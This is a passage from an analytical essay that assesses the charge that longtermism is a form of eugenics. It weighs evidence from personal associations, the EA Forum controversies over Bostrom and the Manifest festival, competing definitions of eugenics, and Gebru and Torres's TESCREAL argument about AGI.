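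If that is right, a critic who looks for compromising names in any large movement will find some, and finding them does not show whether the movement is worse than others. Torres comes close to conceding this when they write that "once you start looking for instances, they begin to appear everywhere". Torres offers this as evidence of how common the attitudes are, but a determined search through thirty years of emails, blogs and podcasts would give the same impression of almost any community.

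But Adelstein goes too far in treating every argument based on a person's associates as a smear. Torres makes claims about a community as well as its doctrine, and the people in a community are obviously relevant to what it is like.

### When association is evidence

Associations are evidence about a community's culture if they are more common there than in a comparable group, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

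Suppose that before reading Torres you think there is a 20 per cent chance that longtermists are unusually tolerant of race science, compared with academics and programmers of similar age and background. A critic then searches the record and finds ten associates with troubling views. If longtermists are unusually tolerant, such a search would succeed 95 per cent of the time. If they are not, it would still succeed 80 per cent of the time, because the group is large and writes a great deal online. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Multiplying your initial odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) by this ratio gives odds of 0.30, so the ten names raise your probability by three percentage points, to 23 per cent.

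Suppose instead that someone randomly selects 100 prominent longtermists and 100 prominent people from the comparison group, applies the same test to both, and finds three times as many such links among the longtermists. Suppose also that this result has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if longtermists are unusually tolerant and a 10 per cent chance if they are not. The result is then six times as likely if they are unusually tolerant, so the odds that they are rise sixfold to 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

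Torres gives no comparison group, so the essay is closer to the first case. But the first case assumes that the critic may pick names from anywhere in a large movement, and some of Torres's names are among longtermism's leading thinkers, of whom there are perhaps a dozen. If several of those thinkers believed in racial differences in intelligence, chance would be a poor explanation, and the 80 per cent would be far too high. However, Torres has clear statements on race from only two people of that standing, Bostrom (in 1996) and Alexander, who is better known as a rationalist blogger than as a longtermist.

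No comparison of this kind could refute longtermism. We would expect to find the same compromising names whether or not the arguments for it are sound, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that they are. The objection has real force here against Torres, who ends a long run of examples about individuals by writing that it "should be clear at this point" why longtermism is eugenics on steroids, because examples about individuals cannot show that.

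The one exception is that people often accept a view partly because they trust those who hold it, and much of longtermism depends on judgements that outsiders can't easily check, such as how likely a particular disaster is. Someone who learns that a forecaster reasons badly about race has some reason to trust that forecaster less on other subjects. They should then examine the arguments more closely, and once they have, the forecaster's opinions on race are no longer relevant.

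### Criticism from inside the movement

The community's own members protested a good deal, which suggests that it did not simply tolerate such views. On 4 March 2023 an anonymous poster on the EA Forum called on Bostrom to step down as director of the Future of Humanity Institute. The poster praised his 2002 paper for launching a field and wanted him to stay at Oxford as a researcher, but argued that his apology had made him seem open to discredited race science and had damaged the institute's relations with the university, staff, funders and collaborators. The poster also quoted the acting director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, who had wanted a "clear and unequivocal disavowal" of race science and was "profoundly disappointed" not to get one.

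Others defended Bostrom's leadership. One commenter credited him with the institute's success as a place that cared about truth, and said that the number of people angry at someone is a poor measure of how badly that person behaved. A former employee, however, supported the call for him to step down, writing under their own name that he could continue his research without being in charge. Bostrom remained director until the institute closed.

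Votes on the EA Forum suggest that many readers disliked both Bostrom's apology and the official response to it. On the forum's *Bostrom apology* page, titotal's criticism of the apology has a score of 151 and the call for Bostrom to resign has 97, while a post arguing that criticism of him stifles honest discussion has −2. The Centre for Effective Altruism's condemnation has only 12. A comment objecting to the condemnation, by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the rationalist forum LessWrong, scored 177. He objected partly because he thought the Centre was claiming to speak for a community it did not accurately represent.

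Thorstad has pursued the wider question longest. In *Blog update*, he calls human biodiversity the latest iteration of modern race science and outlines a series on it, with separate parts on Manifest, Richard Hanania and Alexander. Some of his readers thought he was careless with quotations. He had reported that Alexander, if president, would make Murray "welfare czar". A commenter on Gaensbauer's link post showed that this came from a facetious list that also put Bitcoin's unidentified inventor in charge of the Treasury. Mathers conceded that the list was largely a joke, but thought the names still reflected Alexander's leanings. Another commenter complained that Thorstad never argues that Alexander's claims are false.

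### The speakers at Manifest

Manifest is a festival in Berkeley for people interested in forecasting and in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events. In 2023 its organizers invited Hanania, a right-wing writer who had published white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. After protests, they replaced his talk with a book signing. Thorstad lists the speakers he finds troubling in each year since:

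| Year | Contested guests |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Hanania (book signing), Jonathan Anomaly |
| 2024 | Hanania, Anomaly, Brian Chau, Razib Khan, Stephen Hsu |
| 2025 | Hanania, Hsu, Cremieux |
| 2026 | Khan, Cremieux, Hsu |

The list mixes different kinds of cases. Anomaly is a philosopher who defends liberal eugenics, as many academic ethicists do in some form, and it would be strange to group him with a former white nationalist. Hanania's current views are disputed. Quillette (2024), defending the festival against a critical article in the Guardian, reported that he had apologized for his earlier writing and described his current beliefs as close to mainstream liberalism. His critics point to more recent posts about black people and crime, which he and his defenders say others have misread.

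The organizer who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests in 2024 answered the criticism on the EA Forum. He said he looked for notable people with something interesting to share, did not endorse everything they believed, and found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful". He argued that prediction markets need people who disagree enough to bet against each other, so a festival about them will attract disagreeable people. He and his colleagues had worried beforehand about inviting too many controversial guests, and he had tried to balance them with people who were "warm, kind and gracious".

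A professional forecaster replied that he stays away from Manifest because of these guests and did not want to help balance them out. He also accused Hanania of thinking that pronouns are worse than genocide. Other commenters pointed out that Hanania calls his own anger about pronouns "deranged" in the essay the forecaster had in mind. The forecaster withdrew the example but stood by his objection.

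A single invitation shows little about an organizer's beliefs. Repeated invitations after public protest show more, and Manifest's organizer defended tolerance as a policy. Manifest is not a longtermist event, though, and its guests in 2024 included journalists, economists and the founders of several companies. A critic of the festival counted at least eight special guests who could plausibly be associated with eugenics or human biodiversity. That is about one in seven of the 57 speakers listed on the website, which sounds high for a forecasting conference, though nobody seems to have made a similar count at another one.

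In response to the dispute, JSc (2024) argued in *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* that the movement had a pattern of tolerating such views. JSc, who had worked at effective altruist organisations and had become ashamed to mention it at parties, wanted the Forum to ban discussion of race and IQ and funders to avoid people with a history of promoting race science. One person replied that the movement should work like a university, where academics tolerate speakers their colleagues invite, and that downvoting is enough to deal with bad contributions.

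JSc's own evidence is mixed. Most of the effective altruists JSc had talked to in person were just as appalled, but online comments defending the people involved had received hundreds of upvotes. JSc also observed that none of the other communities they had belonged to had gone through repeated scandals over race science, a comparison missing from Torres's essay. This comparison rests on one person's experience of a handful of groups, and nobody has yet made it systematically.

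## Whether longtermism is a form of eugenics

The biologist Julian Huxley presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and promoted transhumanism. Transhumanism shaped Bostrom's idea of humanity's potential, which longtermists adopted. In the Truthdig essay, Torres concludes from this ancestry, and from the posthuman future longtermists hope for, that longtermism is another instance of what some scholars call the "eternal return of eugenics".

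### From Huxley to Toby Ord

Most of this history is sound. In the 1950s Huxley wrote that once enough people believed in transhumanism, humanity would "at last be consciously fulfilling its real destiny". He also wrote of controlling "the mechanisms of heredity", as Torres notes in the Truthdig primer. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Toby Ord later built his book *The Precipice* around Bostrom's concept of existential risk.

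Torres makes too much of the wording, though. They say Huxley used "almost the exact same words" as Ord, who writes of fulfilling humanity's long-term potential. But people hoped humanity would fulfil its destiny long before anyone thought of eugenics. Bostrom is much better evidence of a connection, because he helped found both organized transhumanism and longtermism.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, tell the history differently in their reply to Torres and Gebru's writing on the TESCREAL movements, which was not aimed at the Truthdig essay in particular. They share some of the pair's criticisms of these philosophies and the rich people who promote them. But they argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that Torres and Gebru ignore, and that treating the philosophies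 as one toxic bundle is a kind of conspiracy theory. They were still disputing the acronym two years later, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

Many progressives were eugenicists, so transhumanism's progressive wing is a poor answer to the charge that the movement is eugenic, though it is a good answer to the charge that it is reactionary. In the Truthdig history of eugenics, Torres describes how reformers across Europe and North America made eugenics part of their programme. Huxley decided in the 1930s, after watching the rise of Nazism, that eugenicists should reject racism, but he was still leading the British Eugenics Society a quarter of a century later.

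### When origins matter

Birth control also has eugenicist origins. An EA Forum post, *You're probably a eugenicist*, points out that Marie Stopes and Margaret Sanger, who pioneered it, both wanted to stop the "unfit" from having children. Stopes's movement handed out cervical caps stamped with the word "Racial". People who use contraception today do so for reasons unrelated to improving a race, so condemning it because of Stopes and Sanger would be a genetic fallacy.

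A belief's origins do matter if people have no other reason to hold it, or if its original purpose has survived under a new name. They can also be a warning. Torres argues that advocates of each new version of eugenics have promised that it had shed the prejudices of the last one, and that this history justifies scepticism about the next promise. This argument from a track record is not fallacious, and it gives good reason to distrust anyone who offers a new and harmless eugenics. But it applies to longtermists only if longtermism is a new eugenics, which is what Torres set out to prove. The case therefore depends on what longtermists want and on what "eugenics" means.

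### What counts as eugenics

Governments kept running coercive programmes long after 1945. Surgeons in Finland sterilized more than 55,000 people between 1951 and 1970. Doctors in Japan forcibly sterilized over 16,500 people under a law passed in 1948 and repealed in 1996. To improve a population in the eugenicists' sense, these programmes had to change who had children across a whole society, so the state had to decide who was unfit.

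In liberal eugenics, parents make the decisions. Because they can select or alter genes directly, even people whom the old eugenicists would have sterilized could have children with the traits they want. Some American companies already sell embryo screening for predicted intelligence.

Bostrom relies on this difference in his apology. He recalls the atrocities committed in the name of eugenics, and observes that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word much more broadly. In that sense it covers giving IVF patients access to genetic screening, which is established practice in Britain and the United States. He would support some uses and oppose others. His account of how most people understand the word is reasonable, but the wide parental choice he favours is a form of liberal eugenics.

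*You're probably a eugenicist*, published partly because of the accusations against Bostrom, goes further and accepts that the label fits nearly everyone. It opens with the case of a German man imprisoned for having sex with his sister, with whom he had four children. On this view, anyone who thinks that close relatives should not have children together, or that sperm banks should screen their donors, is a eugenicist. The post argues that the sensible objection is to murder and forced sterilization, and that critics use the horror of those to discredit every other form of eugenics.

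One of the author's observations supports Torres, who considers the word "liberal" misleading. During the author's pregnancies, clinics provided prenatal screening as a matter of course, without asking whether the author wanted it. The author concludes that there is no clear line between public policy and private choice. If so, parents can be under considerable pressure without being coerced. Not all advocates of enhancement have insisted on free choice, either. As Torres points out, Julian Savulescu once argued that "moral bioenhancement" should be mandatory.

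In *Eugenics offended* (2021), the philosopher Robert Wilson rejects the idea that nearly everyone is a eugenicist. He was replying to Walter Veit and five co-authors, including Peter Singer and Jonathan Anomaly, who had concluded that anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable is a eugenicist. Wilson calls this "simply false", because people can favour testing for other reasons, such as protecting the mother's health or planning a family. In his account, eugenicists try to change the balance of desirable and undesirable traits in a population from one generation to the next. Enhancement is only one way to do this, and others have included immigration restrictions, bans on interracial marriage and the removal of children from their parents.

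Wilson also thinks some philosophers use the word "eugenics" to provoke. Nicholas Agar, one of Veit's co-authors, had recently confessed that his past advocacy of liberal eugenics was "philosophical shit-stirring". But Wilson doesn't want to end the discussion, and he grants that some aspects of eugenics are "perhaps even philosophically defensible".

Mich Ciurria, a philosopher of disability, uses a much broader definition in Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals*, a response to Vice's report on the email. The definition comes from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, for whom eugenics is the effort to "rid society of the human characteristics that we consider to be disabilities". This covers transhumanists, who want to abolish ageing and raise everyone's abilities, but it also covers doctors who vaccinate children against polio. Ciurria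 argues that disability is a valuable form of human diversity. Someone who accepts this has a reason to object to transhumanism whether or not it is called "eugenics", a word that adds only an association with the Nazis.

The three definitions give different answers in the disputed cases:

| Definition of eugenics | Forced sterilization | Parents choosing an embryo for intelligence | Adults enhancing themselves | Preventing extinction |
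|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the balance of traits in a population across generations (Wilson) | Yes | Depends on their aim | Not usually | No |
| Improving the population through interventions (*You're probably a eugenicist*) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Ridding society of traits considered disabilities (Biopolitical Philosophy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Wilson writes that eugenics is fundamentally concerned with "what sorts of people there should be in future generations". A transhumanist who hopes that people will pass on improved genes to their descendants fits this description quite well. Someone trying to prevent a deadly pandemic or a nuclear war is concerned with whether future generations will exist at all. Whether longtermists fit the description depends on how much their view relies on transhumanism.

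### Whether longtermism needs posthumans

By MacAskill's definition, quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), a longtermist only has to regard "positively influencing the longterm future" as a key moral priority. The usual argument for longtermism has three premises, none of which refers to genes or enhancement: future people matter morally, there could be a great many of them, and we can affect how their lives go or whether they live at all.

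The numbers are large even if people stay as they are. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. You can object that merely possible people don't count, or that nobody can know they have reduced the risk by that much, but neither objection is about eugenics.

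Bostrom's most extravagant calculation, which Torres quotes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, depends on a transformed future. Bostrom argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives, then reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people. With 10<sup>16</sup> people on Earth instead of digital ones, that reduction (10<sup>−20</sup>) would save an expected 0.0001 of a life. So anyone who thinks such tiny reductions outweigh everything we could do for people now is relying on a future full of simulated minds. Longtermism as MacAskill defines it does not require that view, although he has told a reporter that he is sympathetic to its strong form.

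Torres's best evidence is how longtermists define a catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom classed any outcome in which people survive but can never become posthuman as an existential disaster. Cremer and Kemp report that he later wrote that permanently ruling out this kind of change in human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". His 2013 typology includes a failure to reach "technological maturity" because progress levels off. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

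Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and this definition doesn't mention posthumans. But he thinks that reaching our full potential would probably involve "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". He adds that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". Torres is right that these are transhumanist hopes, and that Ord gives them a prominent place in his account of what is at stake.

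Longtermists had already replied to a similar criticism in 2021, after Torres published a short book against longtermism. One reply conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were correct, but argued that Ord's version of longtermism escapes them. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would decide what to do with its potential. Its proponents want no radical enhancement or large-scale space settlement until it ends. If people then chose to remain human and stay on Earth, longtermists would not have to regret it.

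Cremer and Kemp see more continuity, regarding the newer definitions as more abstract versions of Bostrom's. They say a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the study of existential risk and rests on three pillars: transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the total amount of well-being) and strong longtermism. They count both *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* among the books it has shaped. They describe the approach as an ideal type, from which individual authors may depart.

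These two accounts are compatible. Cremer and Kemp describe what the field's best-known authors tend to believe, while the 2021 reply was about what a longtermist has to believe. The reply is right about that, because a longtermist can want humanity to survive and keep its options open without wanting it to become posthuman. But it makes Ord sound more neutral than he is. He would let humanity decide, but he has already said that staying as we are would probably waste most of our potential.

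Cremer and Kemp's own objection is that a small group should not define catastrophe for everyone else by its idea of a good future. Transhumanists are few and unusual. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. This objection is more persuasive than an appeal to Huxley, and it would be fair even if transhumanists had no ties to eugenicists.

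The passage in a longtermist book that comes closest to eugenics is by MacAskill, who worries that technological progress will stall if the population shrinks. According to Torres, he suggests that society could make up for the missing researchers by cloning scientists as able as Einstein and training them from an early age, or by genetically engineering people to be better at research. This proposal concerns which traits future people should inherit for society's benefit, and it would count as positive eugenics under Wilson's definition. But MacAskill treats it as one of several possible remedies. Another is to replace human researchers with AI, which would make the genetic methods unnecessary.

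### The argument Torres promised

In the first essay, Torres predicted that if powerful people in rich countries put longtermism into practice, societies would become more homogeneous, people would lose much of their liberty, global inequality would grow, and white supremacy would become even more entrenched. Torres promised to argue for this in the next article. In the primer, they again promised to show that the old and new eugenics are "not so different in practice". At the end of their history of eugenics, they announced an article on longtermism's "inherently eugenicist aims".

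The next article, which Truthdig labelled Part II, came out in June 2023 and is about AI. Torres discusses eugenics only briefly in it, repeating the points about Huxley and Bostrom's 2002 paper and referring readers to an earlier article for the details. It is the final instalment, according to the series page, which Torres curated. Truthdig also filed a transcript under the series, from a live event called *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, at which Torres and Gebru discussed the TESCREAL movements. In August 2023, Torres returned to the destruction that utopian projects can cause. Torres may have made parts of the promised argument there or elsewhere, but it is in none of the four articles in the series.

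In Part II, Torres raises a different worry about longtermism in practice, asking what people who seek a paradise of astronomical value would not do to protect it. Torres cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop dangerous AI. The worry is serious, but it applies to any movement that expects a utopia, including those with no interest in heredity, so it doesn't show that longtermists would produce the society the eugenicists wanted.

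Someone could argue that rich parents would probably be the first to buy embryo selection, that other parents might then feel they had to follow, and that many might choose the same few traits. That argument would be about the market in reproductive technology, and most of it would hold whether or not anyone cared about the far future.

### Artificial general intelligence and the risk of extinction

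In a 2024 paper on the TESCREAL bundle, published in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres apply the eugenics charge to the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform almost any intellectual task. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument, which divides eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL movements exemplify it. They say these movements share eugenicist roots, many members, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes, including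 an obsession with IQ. They also say the movements have used billions of dollars from sympathetic donors and investors to drive the race to build AGI, which Gebru and Torres see as a quest for a superior being.

This stretches the word "eugenics" a long way, since an AI system has no genes and training one neither causes nor prevents anyone's birth. The remaining connection is an analogy between two groups of people who prize intelligence and want more of it. The bundle also explains less than it seems to. Torres includes in it both the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers developing AI a moral obligation, and Yudkowsky, who has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI. They may share a vision of the future, but that vision evidently doesn't determine whether they support building advanced AI. Torres also acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want to make money.

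Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on Julian Huxley or the rest of this history. They argue that engineers can test a product properly only if they know what it is for. Nobody can specify every use of a system meant to do everything, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They conclude that the companies building such systems are building something unsafe.

Other writers have used the charge of eugenics against people who worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes some AI ethics researchers who trace all such concerns to eugenics and think this undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI with human aims. *Whose Safety?* (2026), on anti-Blackness and AI safety, still relies on Gebru and Torres's account of the field's roots.

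But whether AI could cause human extinction depends on what future systems will be able to do, what they will try to do and whether anyone can stop them. Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is not evidence about any of these. The fear doesn't depend on longtermism either. Someone who gives no weight to future generations should still be alarmed by a 1 per cent chance of losing all eight billion people now alive, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

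Gebru and Torres have a legitimate complaint about how companies use fears about humanity's future. They argue that a company can call itself a guardian of that future while it sells unsafe products and avoids responsibility for the harm those products do now. If so, regulators should hold the company to account for that harm, and would still need to find out whether its systems could cause worse harm.
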